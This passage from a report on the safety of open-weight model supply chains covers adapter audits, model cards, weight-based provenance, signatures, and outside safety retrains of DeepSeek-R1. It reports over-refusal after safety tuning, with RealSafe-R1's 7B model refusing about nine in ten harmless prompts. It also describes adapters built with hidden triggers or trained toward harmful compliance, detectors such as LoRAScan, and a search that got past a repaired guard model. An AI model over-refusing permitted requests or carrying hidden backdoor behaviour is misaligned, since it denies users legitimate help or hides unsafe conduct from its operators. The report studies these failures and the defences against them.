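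| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters drawn | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Loaded successfully | 35 | 27 | 62 |
| Named a different base model | 15 | 26 | 41 |
| Had a near-zero norm | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Passed both checks | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Of the adapters that loaded, 41 (66%) named a different base model. Much of this comes from the search, because looking for Mistral 7B adapters also brings up ones for versions 0.1 and 0.2. These account for almost all of the Mistral mismatches, and an adapter isn't mislabelled if its configuration file correctly names version 0.2.

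The audit can't show how many of the 41 had wrong labels, because the check relies on the uploader's own declaration. An adapter whose file falsely named Llama 3.1 would pass. The paper's one clear example of a labelling error is an adapter whose hub page listed it for Llama 3.1 while its configuration file named Llama 3. The repository's name included "Llama-3-8B", so a careful user could have noticed the error.

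Matching names exactly may also create false mismatches. The researchers' target was a copy of Llama 3.1 from an account other than Meta's, and they don't explain how they treated adapters that named Meta's original.

The 7.5% pass rate is therefore roughly the chance that a random search result fits the user's exact model and has a measurable effect, not a measure of how many adapters are defective. The chance was similar for other models, with 4 of 40 adapters passing for Llama-3.2-1B, 5 of 40 for Llama-3.2-3B and 3 of 40 for Qwen2.5-7B. Opening the configuration file is a minimum check for anyone who picks adapters by search.

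### The damage from one mismatched adapter

The researchers also measured what happens when a user overlooks these problems. They added several adapters at once to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The losses come from unrounded scores:

| Adapters added | Score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7% | – |
| Four that passed the audit | 61.5% | 9.2 |
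| The same four and the near-empty one | 61.2% | 9.6 |
| The same four and the mismatched one | 38.1% | 32.7 |
| Two that passed, the near-empty one and the mismatched one | 49.1% | 21.7 |

The paper's main comparison is between losses of 9.2 and 21.7 points, both for sets of four adapters. The near-empty adapter made almost no difference, so the mismatched one must have caused nearly all of the extra loss.

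It is less certain that the mismatch itself caused the harm. That adapter's norm was 46, almost three times the largest norm among the adapters that passed, and a change that large might have lowered Llama 3's maths scores too. The researchers didn't test the adapter on Llama 3 or compare it with an equally large one made for Llama 3.1. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, adapters still helped after the base model had changed, so a mismatch doesn't always do this much harm.

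A short trial would not have exposed the problem. On ten short prompts, the model with the mismatched adapter chose the same next token as the original model 80% of the time, and so did the model with the coding adapter that passed.

Neither check tests whether an adapter is safe. An adapter that names the right model and has an acceptable norm can still make the model comply with harmful requests, which the researchers describe as a separate problem.

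### What model cards disclose

A user would normally look for safety information in the model card. Laufer and colleagues, who traced the Granite derivatives, examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that 67% had a card, with a median length of about 240 words. Nearly every model with a declared parent or child had a card.

A parent model's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivatives have a card with words such as "automatically generated". A fine-tune's card may therefore omit safety tests described in the developer's card, and not report whether the fine-tune still passes them. In 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs, the child had a different licence from its parent, usually a less restrictive one.

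Studies differ on how many model cards discuss safety. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models in January 2026 and found safety-specific fields for 75.2%. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that about 65% of 100 cards covered safety evaluation, often superficially.

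Two much larger studies found far less risk information. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) looked at 64,116 model cards with a section on risks and found no substantive information about risk in about 85% of them. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used software to search the repositories of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each and found a safety-risk assessment for 9.8%.

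| Study | Models or cards | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded models | Safety-specific fields | 75.2% |
| *AI Transparency Atlas* | 100 cards | Any coverage of safety evaluation | About 65% |
| *The AI Model Risk Catalog* | 64,116 cards with a risk section | Substantive risk information | About 15% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models | A safety-risk field that software could fill | 9.8% |

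Popular models from large developers probably have better cards than the average upload, which would explain part of the gap. The studies also counted different things. Keywords and headings are easy to find, but a card can have both without any test results. Chae and colleagues complain that safety sections often give only a general warning that the model may produce harmful content, without describing how anyone tested it.

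The 9.8% figure may be too low, however, because the software must have missed a lot of information that a person could read. It found evaluation metrics for none of the 97,940 models, while *AI Transparency Atlas* found them in over 90% of its cards.

None of the four percentages counts cards that report a safety test result, which is what someone choosing a fine-tune most needs. The share of risk sections without real information rose from 8% in the risk catalogue's snapshot up to 2022 to 85% in its snapshot up to 2024. A likely reason is that more uploaders now start from a template and leave that section unfinished.

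A model's popularity is a poor guide to how well it is documented. Among the top 500 models, Chae and colleagues found practically no relation between downloads and the number of safety-related keywords, while the developer's identity mattered much more. Citations are a more useful clue. In a study by Erfan and colleagues, software detected a statement of technical limitations for 49% of models that cited both a paper and a dataset, but for only 7% of models that cited neither.

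### Recovering an undeclared parent

A card can also leave out which model the uploader started from. Hugging Face has a metadata field for the base model, but it is optional and nobody verifies it. More than 60% of models on the hub have no documented parent, according to earlier research that Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) cite in *modelDNA*.

The weights themselves contain evidence of ancestry. Two models that start from different random numbers end up with unrelated weights, while fine-tuning usually changes existing weights only slightly. A program can therefore take the same positions in two models, treat the numbers there as lists x and y, and calculate their similarity:

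cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖‖y‖)

The comparison gives a result close to 1 for a model and its fine-tune and close to 0 for unrelated models. Bin Adil and Aamir got 0.998 when they compared a compressed copy of Mistral-7B with the original, and 0.003 when they compared the copy with an unrelated model of the same shape.

The free program modelDNA compares two models by sampling about half a million numbers from each matrix it examines. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it reads 100 to 300 MB instead of downloading all 15 GB, and takes about two minutes on an ordinary computer. It combines the similarity between the samples with three other measures, including how the spread of the weights varies from layer to layer, to calculate the probability that the models are related. It reports a match at 90% or above and inconclusive evidence between 50% and 90%.

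Bin Adil and Aamir tested the program on models whose publishers had documented the parent model. It picked the right parent from eight candidates for all 13 scored models and made no false matches in 107 comparisons with unrelated models.

Zero errors in 107 comparisons is a good result, but the test was small, and a true error rate of almost 3% is still compatible with it. The program's reference collection has 37 base models, so even a 1% error rate per comparison could produce a false match in about 31% of scans of unrelated models, if the errors were independent. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst possible mistake and recommend describing a match as statistically consistent with derivation, not as proof of it.

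The test also left out closely related versions of the true parent, which are the hardest wrong answers to rule out. Some fine-tunes match versions 0.1 and 0.3 of Mistral-7B about equally well, and the program then reports a tie. Version differences like these caused most of the mismatches in the adapter audit. Comparing weights can't identify the right version for an adapter file, because the file holds only a change to the base model's weights, not the weights themselves. The method becomes useful once someone has merged the adapter into a model and uploaded the result.

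*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared several such methods on more than 110 pairs of models. The paper's own method measures the overall size of each matrix, lists these sizes from the first layer to the last, and checks how closely the lists for two models rise and fall together. It could distinguish independently trained models from models of different sizes in the same series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, which older methods often failed to do.

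The older methods also gave high scores to models that share a base, which may be the more important result for safety. Checking whether an unlabelled model descends from an uncensored one requires detecting inherited weights, and Qwen's 3B and 7B models don't inherit weights from each other.

### Working out what went into a merge

Merges are harder to trace because they have several parents. Suppose y is the sampled list for a merged model, x₀ the list for the original base model, and x₁ and x₂ the lists for two fine-tunes. Most merging methods roughly average the weights, so modelDNA looks for the proportions b₁ and b₂ that best fit:

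y − x₀ ≈ b₁(x₁ − x₀) + b₂(x₂ − x₀)

For example, suppose the base has the values (1.00, 1.00) at two positions, one fine-tune has (1.10, 1.00), another has (1.00, 1.20) and the merge has (1.06, 1.08). After subtracting the base from each, the merge's changes equal 60% of the first fine-tune's changes plus 40% of the second's. Subtracting the base is essential because fine-tunes of the same model are so similar that fitting their raw weights would give unreliable proportions, while the changes made by different training runs usually point in quite different directions.

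Monarch-7B is a merge of three fine-tunes. Its maker published the merge weights as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the program recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. But it labelled the result ambiguous because two of the fine-tunes were very similar and the merging method had added a lot of noise.

The user has to supply a list of models that might be ingredients, and an incomplete list gives misleading proportions. In one test where the true parent was missing from the list, the program gave a grandparent a weight of 0.44. A user worried about an uncensored ingredient has to already suspect a particular model and add it to the list.

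Weight comparisons can miss a model's origins in other ways. The program found no match for a model whose maker had added extra layers, and a determined publisher can disguise where weights came from. Training a model on another model's written answers copies none of that model's weights, so a comparison should reveal that DeepSeek's version of Qwen-14B came from Qwen, but not that its training data came from R1.

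### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets people check whether a file is exactly the one that a particular publisher released, a narrower check than ancestry methods provide. The publisher's software calculates a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can then use the publisher's public key to check the signature. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a specification for signing models this way.

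A valid signature shows that the holder of the key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the model card is accurate, that the uploader named the right base model or that the file is safe, since the maker of a harmful adapter can also sign it.

A developer's signature also stops applying when someone else converts the model, for example by compressing it for home computers, because the file's hash changes. The person who compressed it can sign the new file, but that signature shows only who published the copy. Many people get their models from redistributors, so the developer's signature would often not help them. Comparing the copy's weights with the original's could give some evidence that the copy came from the developer's model.

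A hash is useful even without a signature. *Audit Before You Merge* lists part of the hash of each tested adapter, so a reader can check whether a download is the same file. A group that publishes safety tests of a patch could do the same, which would prevent confusion if the uploader later replaced the patch under the same name.

There seems to be no public count of how many models on Hugging Face or other large hubs have signatures.

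### What a bill of materials adds

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a product. For an AI model, it can name the datasets, licence, version and known limitations. SPDX and CycloneDX, two formats software companies already use for these lists, now have fields for AI models. A hospital with fifty models could search the lists to find every model that used a faulty dataset, instead of reading fifty model cards.

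Erfan and colleagues tested how complete these lists would be. They used a generator from OWASP, a software security non-profit, to create a CycloneDX list from each model's public repository. They didn't collect lists that uploaders had published, so their study can't show how many uploaders make them.

The lists scored 54 out of 100 on average for completeness, and none scored above 68.7. The average overstates how informative they are, because about 44 points, before penalties, came from categories that mostly cover basic identification, such as the model's name, version and licence. The category for datasets, limitations, safety and similar information contributed about 6 of a possible 30 points. The software found dataset information for 39% of models and a licence for 73%. Nearly every list had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained anything meaningful.

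As with the model cards, the generator may have caused some of the gaps. Errors in complete lists are a more serious problem for safety. The generator copies what the uploader wrote, so a false statement about the base model ends up in the list. A high score also doesn't mean that a list comes from the original developer, because compressed copies made up a large share of the 269 models with the highest score.

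A stronger record of an adapter's origin would be made during training. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, a program that creates a signed list while a model trains, including hashes of the training data. This makes the record harder to alter afterwards, but the maker has to use the program from the start, and it can't certify that the data were good.

### Screening for behaviour that ordinary tests miss

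An adapter's maker can train it to behave normally until a prompt contains a particular trigger, so it can pass ordinary tests and still misbehave in use. Casper and colleagues note that long supply chains give more people a chance to introduce such behaviour.

*LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and co-authors, 2026) proposes a detector for people who trust the base model but not the adapter. The detector checks each prompt while the adapter is in use and rejects those that seem to contain a trigger, so the user can keep an adapter that is otherwise useful.

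In each place where an adapter attaches to the model, its matrix A first turns the model's signal into a few numbers, and B then expands them again. LoRAScan measures how large the numbers after A are for each token of the prompt. If M is the largest of these measurements and m is their average, the score for that place is:

s = M log(1 + M/m)

The score is high when one token causes a much stronger reaction than the others. If the average is 2, a peak of 4 gives a score of 4.4 and a peak of 8 gives 12.9.

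Before using the adapter, the program runs 40 ordinary prompts to measure normal scores. It keeps only the 5% of places where the scores vary least, because an unusual score is easiest to detect there. For each new prompt, it calculates how far the scores in these places are above their normal averages, and rejects the prompt if the combined result is too high.

The researchers tested LoRAScan on 75 adapters with hidden triggers, made for five models and covering five types of attack. It rejected 98.5% of 12,475 prompts with triggers and let through 96.6% of 12,475 prompts without them. ONION, an older detector that examines only the text of the prompt, caught 72.1% of the prompts with triggers. Choosing the right places to monitor was crucial, as LoRAScan caught only 54.9% when it monitored a random 5% of them.

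LoRAScan's false alarms could be a serious problem in practice. If one prompt in 10,000 contained a trigger, LoRAScan would probably catch it but would also reject about 340 harmless prompts. The researchers chose a threshold that would reject about 0.1% of ordinary prompts if the scores followed a bell curve, but it rejected 3.4%.

All 75 adapters contained a trigger, so the test doesn't measure how often the program would reject prompts to an adapter without one, which is probably the most common kind on a hub. The researchers acknowledge that attackers who know about the method could try to avoid it, but they report no test against such attackers.

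LoRAScan requires the adapter's own matrices, so a user who downloads a model with the adapter already merged into its weights can't run it. Compressing the model doesn't help either, because it only slightly weakened the hidden behaviour in the researchers' tests.

LoRAScan also does not catch adapters that are openly unsafe. The adapted versions of one base model complied with 24.7% of harmful requests that contained no trigger, and LoRAScan did not change this rate. An operator would still need ordinary safety tests, and perhaps a guard model.

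### Reading an adapter's purpose from its weights

A hub might prefer to check an adapter once, at upload, without running it. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, tested whether an adapter's weights show what it was trained to do.

Paul made 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Ten were healthy, trained on good answers. Eight were trained with rewards for harmful answers over harmless ones, and six with rewards for unhelpful answers over helpful ones. Ten came from a calculation that changed the weights directly, without training, and four were left over from a pilot study.

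For each adapter, Paul measured the size of the change BA in every layer, how evenly it was spread over different directions, and how closely its main directions matched those of an average healthy adapter. Using these measurements, a simple classifier perfectly separated healthy adapters from all the others, and it also separated every pair of groups.

Direction was by far the most useful measure. In the pilot study, size alone wasn't enough to distinguish training on harmful answers from training on unhelpful ones. The norm check from the adapter audit can therefore show that an adapter has an effect, but not what that effect is.

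The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem, partly because the main test set had only 11 adapters. More importantly, all the healthy adapters were made with supervised fine-tuning, and all those trained on harmful or unhelpful answers were made with direct preference optimisation. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise the training method rather than the harm. Testing this would require healthy adapters made with preference optimisation.

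The comparison between harmful and unhelpful training avoids this problem because both groups of adapters were trained with the same method. But within each group, the adapters differed mainly in how long they were trained, so the test adapters were probably very similar to those used to train the classifier.

The classifier, which had learned from preference-trained adapters, failed completely on adapters made by a method it had not seen. It rated every directly calculated adapter as healthier than every preference-trained one. The calculated adapters made the model write nonsense, so this may not be a fair test of other methods that produce working adapters, but it does show that a clean result from such a classifier can be wrong.

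Paul also tested the adapters on 330 harmful instructions. On average, the model complied with 26.6% of them when using adapters trained on harmful answers and 11.2% when using healthy adapters. Across 24 adapters, the classifier's score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with harmful compliance, mostly because it separated the healthy adapters from the rest. Adapters trained on unhelpful answers scored about as high as those trained on harmful answers, although they raised compliance by only about four points.

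All the adapters in the study had the same base model and rank, and Paul had made the bad ones on purpose. A medical adapter that lost some safety by accident may leave a much fainter trace, or none that this classifier would recognise. To screen uploads this way, a hub would need known good and bad examples for each base model and training method, and would still have to run safety tests on anything the classifier flagged.

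## Repairs by outside groups and shared upkeep of safety tools

Inspecting a model or adapter can reveal a fault, but someone still has to fix it, then publish and maintain the new version. Several outside groups have tried to do this for DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released with open weights in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, so it writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. DeepSeek also released six smaller "distilled" models, existing Qwen and Llama models that it trained on R1's outputs. These run on much cheaper hardware, but they comply with harmful requests more often than ordinary instruct models of the same size.

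### RealSafe-R1

R1 often mentions a risk in its reasoning and then helps anyway. In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took this as a sign that the model could recognise harmful requests but hadn't learned what to do about them. The researchers, from Tsinghua University, the company RealAI and two other universities, gave R1 harmful requests along with an instruction to refuse whenever its reasoning turned up a clear risk. They kept only the refusals, 10,000 to plainly worded requests and 5,000 to disguised ones, and used them to fine-tune five distilled models.

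R1 had written the examples, so they resembled the text the distilled models already produced. The researchers argue that this resemblance protected the models' reasoning. Their explanation fits Fraser and colleagues' finding that training on familiar answers does less damage.

On 313 harmful requests, the largest model's average compliance score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to zero. With requests that an automated attack had rewritten, it fell from 0.73 to 0.27. The next table comes from XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous:

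| Model size | Unsafe prompts refused, before | After | Harmless prompts answered, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 35.5% | 85.5% | 78.4% | 18.4% |
| 7B | 35.5% | 98.0% | 90.0% | 9.6% |
| 8B | 24.5% | 87.0% | 90.8% | 56.8% |
| 14B | 24.5% | 87.0% | 94.0% | 74.8% |
| 32B | 26.5% | 81.0% | 94.0% | 79.2% |

Zhang and colleagues describe this as "a slight increase in refusals on safe inputs", but the 7B model now refuses about nine in ten harmless prompts of this kind. The training data probably explain this, since all 15,000 requests were ones the models should refuse, and none were borderline requests that deserved help.

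Reasoning held up much better. The average score on five tests changed by −0.1 to +2.4 points, but one of those tests measures truthfulness, and every model improved on it. On the other four, which cover maths, science and coding, four of the models lost 0.8 to 1.9 points on average and the 14B model gained 1.2. Coding scores fell slightly at every model size.

The project's Hugging Face account, RealSafe, wrote a model card for the 7B model that gives reasoning scores and refusal rates for harmful requests, but no test on harmless prompts. Someone choosing the model from this card would therefore miss the model's worst fault.

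### STAR-1

A group led from the University of California, Santa Cruz, got similar safety gains with far less data. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) started with about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates, leaving 40,961. They sorted these into eight categories of harm and wrote a short policy for each. R1 then answered every request using the relevant policy, and GPT-4o graded the results on safety, use of the right rules and soundness of reasoning. Only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three.

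To cut these to 1,000 without losing variety, the researchers gave each example a score:

score = p_s × p_c

Here p_s is the share of all examples that come from the same source as the example being scored, and p_c is the share in the same category. An example whose source supplied 30% of the data and whose category made up 20% would score 0.06. If either share was below average, the score was zero. The researchers removed the highest-scoring example, recalculated the scores and repeated until 1,000 examples were left.

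They fine-tuned five distilled models on these examples and compared them with the instruct models that Alibaba and Meta had released at the same sizes:

| Model | Safe answers, before | After | Instruct model | Reasoning, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 35.8% | 90.3% | 81.6% | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 45.4% | 93.3% | 80.7% | 60.4% | 57.4% |
| Llama 8B | 55.7% | 94.6% | 85.0% | 56.3% | 55.2% |
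| Qwen 14B | 64.5% | 95.6% | 86.5% | 70.2% | 68.8% |
| Qwen 32B | 68.4% | 96.1% | 88.0% | 74.8% | 76.1% |

On average, safety scores rose by 40 points and reasoning scores fell by 1.1. One of the five reasoning tests has only 30 questions, so one answer on it changes a model's average by 0.7 points. Only the 7B model's loss of 3.0 points stands out.

Careful selection seems to have mattered more than quantity. When the researchers trained the two smallest models on all 40,000 examples from an earlier safety dataset, about 71% of the answers were safe, around 20 percentage points lower than with STAR-1. The written reasoning also mattered, at least for small models. Without it, only 54.1% of the 1.5B model's answers were safe, compared with 89.5% for the 8B model.

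These models also refused too much. To correct this, Wang and colleagues wrote harmless lookalikes of the 1,000 requests, had R1 answer them, and kept 915. Adding such examples to the training data raised the share of borderline harmless prompts answered by two of the models from 68.9% to 78.1%, but the share of safe answers fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. That is a reasonable tradeoff for many uses, but the group didn't release the corrected models. According to the group's model card, UCSC-VLAA's *STAR1-R1-Distill-7B*, the published models were trained on the original 1,000 examples. The harmless examples are a separate download, so a user who wants the correction has to repeat the training.

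### R1 1776 and what counts as a repair

Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained the full-size R1 for a different reason. R1 refuses many questions about Chinese politics or answers them with official slogans, and Perplexity's *R1 1776* states that the new version removes "Chinese Communist Party censorship". The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that the company identified about 300 censored subjects, collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages and trained the model on factual answers. Perplexity didn't disclose where the answers came from.

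Microsoft later made its own version, MAI-DS-R1. It used about 350,000 examples on subjects where R1 was biased, and another 110,000 about safety. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* compares all three models:

| | DeepSeek-R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked questions answered | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| How well the answers fit the question (0 to 4) | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |
| Attack success rate, answers | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |
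| Attack success rate, written reasoning | 39.4% | 32.5% | 13.4% |
| School maths in English | 97.2% | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| School maths in Chinese | 88.0% | 79.6% | 90.0% |

R1 1776 did what Perplexity wanted, and there is little sign that it became more dangerous. Its attack success rate rose by four points, or 13 requests out of 320, while its written reasoning became safer. However, its maths score in Chinese fell by 8.4 points. Perplexity had reported no loss of reasoning ability, and testing only in English would have supported that claim. Microsoft ran this comparison and included a competing model of its own, but the results do show that a model can learn to answer political questions while also learning to refuse more harmful requests.

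The 99.1% figure may be too high. A developer who posts as xlr8harder tried 50 politically sensitive requests on several models and found that R1 1776 still refused many of them in Chinese, according to BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds*. Microsoft's 3,300 prompts cover 11 languages, so a weakness in one language might barely affect the average.

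Calling R1 1776 a repair assumes that R1's behaviour was a fault. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to separate ordinary safety refusals from what it calls local censorship. A refusal is global if R1 and a set of other models all refuse the request, and local if only R1 does. The researchers discarded every prompt that any of three American models flagged as harmful, then kept the roughly 10,030 remaining prompts that R1 censored.

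This filter matters for anyone who wants to remove political refusals. An older collection has 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese topics, but OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of them, because many were harmful requests in a Chinese setting. A group that trained a model to answer the whole collection would weaken the model's refusals of harmful requests while believing it was only removing censorship.

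Counting refusals would also miss most of the behaviour. R1 openly refused only 2.7% of the 10,030 prompts. It answered the rest with stock responses favourable to China, without its usual reasoning, so a test that looks for refusal phrases would count those responses as compliance.

A weakness of the definition in *R1dacted* is that it depends on the models chosen for comparison, which may share a bias. According to Fortune (2026), Meta's Oversight Board found that models from four American companies, including Meta, declined to criticise governments more than twice as often when the country restricts political speech. The definition would count a refusal that all of these models share as ordinary safety.

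Huawei and Zhejiang University have changed R1 in the opposite direction. Their DeepSeek-R1-Safe is meant to avoid politically sensitive subjects as well as toxic speech and incitement to crime. Huawei says it succeeds on nearly 100% of plain requests and 40% of disguised ones, and loses less than 1% of its performance, according to The Standard's *China's Huawei co-develops DeepSeek model, improves censoring*. Chinese regulators require public AI models to reflect "socialist values", so a company in China could reasonably regard Huawei's version as the repaired one and R1 1776 as a legal risk. Microsoft warns operators on its model card that political answers may conflict with local laws.

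Nobody has the authority to decide for every user whether R1 1776 is a repair. For someone who wants accurate history, R1's stock answers are a fault, and R1 1776 can reasonably be called a repair. The case would be stronger if Perplexity had disclosed its sources, because outsiders could then check whether the new answers are accurate or merely different. But R1 1776 is not a safety patch in the sense of making the model refuse harmful requests more often, and a user who needs that would be better off with MAI-DS-R1.

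### Are any of these releases maintained?

The public pages for these models show few signs of maintenance:

| Release | Last recorded change | Safety tests on its page | Version history or named maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe-R1 | April 2025 (8B model) | Harmful requests only (7B model) | Neither |
| STAR-1 | April 2025 | None, but a link to the paper | Authors, but no maintainer |
| R1 1776 | Not given | Political questions only | Neither |
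| MAI-DS-R1 | June 2025 | Harmful requests and political questions | "Version 1", with Microsoft as publisher |

In July 2026, UCSC-VLAA's collection page, *STAR-1* (2025), still listed 4 April 2025 as the last update for all five models and all three datasets. The early file history of UCSC-VLAA's *STAR1-R1-Distill-32B* has seven commits, all from one contributor. In April 2025, the model card for RealAI's *RealSafe-R1-14B* contained only its title.

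None of the four deserves to be called maintained. Microsoft's comes closest, but even its summary wrongly describes the model as having "blocked 99.3% of samples", when it answered them. The error appears on both Microsoft's model site and Hugging Face.

Shared names also cause confusion. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) introduced a model called DeepSeek-R1-Safe before Huawei announced what appears to be a different model with the same name. A user who reads that DeepSeek-R1-Safe passed a test needs to find out which model was tested.

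A model left unchanged for a year isn't necessarily worse for it, but both academic groups had measured serious over-refusal, and one had a partial fix. Computing costs can't have stopped them from updating their models. The training log in RealAI's *RealSafe-R1-8B* records a run of 34 minutes, and STAR-1's 8B model took 45 minutes on eight workstation graphics cards. The researchers more likely considered the work finished once they had published the paper.

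Low demand may also have played a part. On Hugging Face, the RealSafe 7B model had 349 downloads in a month and MAI-DS-R1 had 284, compared with 57,030 for R1 1776. The counts come from different months, but R1 1776's is more than 160 times either of the others. People had also made 11 fine-tunes and 12 compressed versions of R1 1776, any of which may have inherited its weaker performance on maths in Chinese.

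### How software projects handle security fixes

In well-run software projects, anyone who finds a security flaw reports it privately to the maintainers. The maintainers write a fix, release it under a new version number and publish a notice listing the affected versions. Automatic tools then warn other projects that still depend on those versions. If a release turns out to be faulty, the maintainers can mark it as withdrawn in the package registry, and installers then skip it unless a user asks for exactly that version.

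Software projects often write down who may maintain them and who may approve or publish changes. LibreHealth, a community that makes health software, requires each of its projects to list its maintainers in a file. In the weather-forecasting project Anemoi, a named security group controls who can publish packages and gives final approval to sensitive changes. Many small software projects have no such rules, so these examples represent good practice rather than the average.

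Most of this routine would also work for models. Hubs already store the history of each file, and a model card has room for a version number, a contact address and a list of known faults. Marking a faulty version as withdrawn would warn users, as it does with software.

A programmer can often fix a software fault by correcting a few lines and leaving the rest of the program alone, whereas further training can change any of a model's answers. STAR-1's extra examples reduced over-refusal but also made the model slightly less safe. Each new version of a safety patch therefore needs the full set of tests again, not only a test of the fault it was meant to fix.

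A trained fix may also only make a failure rarer. Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, released an adapter for an open guard model that cut one kind of failure from 75% to between 0.8% and 1.6%. An intensive search still got past the repaired guard on 47 of 50 items.

### The ROOST Model Community

The most organised attempt at shared upkeep so far is for guard models. Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST) is a non-profit that provides free software for moderating online platforms. On 29 October 2025, it launched the ROOST Model Community alongside OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model that follows a policy written by its operator. ROOST had spent months helping to identify what developers needed, testing the model and writing documentation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). The chat platform Discord and the companies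 SafetyKit and Tomoro were also early testers.

Anyone can join the community, whose members are mainly researchers and people who run safety work on platforms. Companies that make the models take part as "partners". Users can start discussions and report problems in the community's public GitHub repository. In the model card *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, OpenAI commits to "incorporating user feedback and jointly iterating on future releases". The card sets no timetable and has no version history, so a user who reports a fault can't learn from it whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

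According to ROOST's *model community*, the repository holds discussions and issues, and ROOST would like members to add guides to particular models and uses. The page describes building safety models as a separate field and not the community's main purpose, so the community is closer to a users' group than to a team of maintainers.

Its first large event was a hackathon in San Francisco on 8 December 2025, which ROOST ran with OpenAI and Hugging Face. The 75 participants wrote and tested policies, compared models or built applications. Chang, Jernite and Shen describe several projects in *Open Collaboration in Action*. One team tested how the guard handled policies and prompts in languages other than English, particularly for humanitarian work. Another examined which controversial statements the guard labelled good when it had no policy, and a third built an assistant for reviewing users'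 appeals. Projects like these can find faults that a model's maker didn't think to look for, but someone still has to maintain the prototypes after the event.

Chang and colleagues also report that an image classifier from Falconsai that detects sexual content had 90.5 million downloads a month, the second most of any model on Hugging Face. Some safety tools from outside the large companies are therefore in demand, even though RealSafe-R1 and STAR-1 have small audiences.

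The clearest product of 2026 is a set of policies for protecting teenagers, which OpenAI released through the community in March. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) lists six subjects: graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent role-play, and age-restricted goods. OpenAI wrote the policies with advice from two outside organisations, Common Sense Media and everyone.ai. Since then, everyone.ai has written a policy about chatbots that encourage teenagers to depend on them too much. OpenAI calls its set a starting point and says it doesn't include all of the company's internal rules.

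Groups can share the upkeep of policies like these much more easily than that of a model's weights, because the policies are plain text. A school in Brazil could translate one, add a rule and propose the change to everyone else without training anything. Reviewers could see which sentence had changed, but they would still have to test the effect, because a guard can misapply a clearly written rule.

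### Who governs the community?

Chang and colleagues write that ROOST exists to build "open, community-governed safety tools and resources". That description has some basis in its software projects, which include a rules engine called Osprey and a review dashboard called Coop. Anyone can copy and change the code of both. ROOST's *Open by Design* describes a light set of rules for such projects, with a Technical Design Committee of practitioners who step in when contributors can't agree. It isn't clear whether this committee has any say over the Model Community. ROOST's *Platforms & Communication* calls GitHub the public record of its projects but allows decisions to be made elsewhere.

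The claim is much weaker for the models. OpenAI decides whether to retrain gpt-oss-safeguard, on what data and when. Members can advise the company, but they have no vote and no access to the training data. ROOST's GitHub profile lists OpenAI, Google, Discord and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt among its founding partners. ROOST would therefore have to criticise its own backers if a guard from OpenAI or Google performed badly, though this doesn't prove that they control its decisions. The community also promises its members that it works only with high-quality models they can trust.

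ROOST and OpenAI also describe gpt-oss-safeguard differently. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* calls it a moderation model "currently used in some of the most consequential products". OpenAI says its products use an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, and that gpt-oss-safeguard is an open-weight implementation of the same approach. OpenAI can therefore improve Safety Reasoner without updating the public model.

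ROOST promises that the model "can never be withdrawn or rolled back", so users would keep it even if OpenAI changed its mind. The licence also lets them modify it and publish the result. If OpenAI stopped updating the model, the community could continue the work on its own copy. It would need people willing to train and test new versions of the 117-billion-parameter guard or the smaller 21-billion-parameter one, and it would have to persuade operators to switch. PolyGuard and HiveTraceGuard-Pro show that academic groups and small companies can build good guards from other developers' models, so this is feasible. However, the community would have to take on the model building it now leaves to its partners.

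## Rules set by hubs, licences and law

A hub can delete an upload, a developer can set licence conditions, and a government can ban a product or fine a company. These powers matter only if someone notices a breach and acts on it, and much of the evidence so far is about breaches that nobody stopped.

### What Hugging Face prohibits

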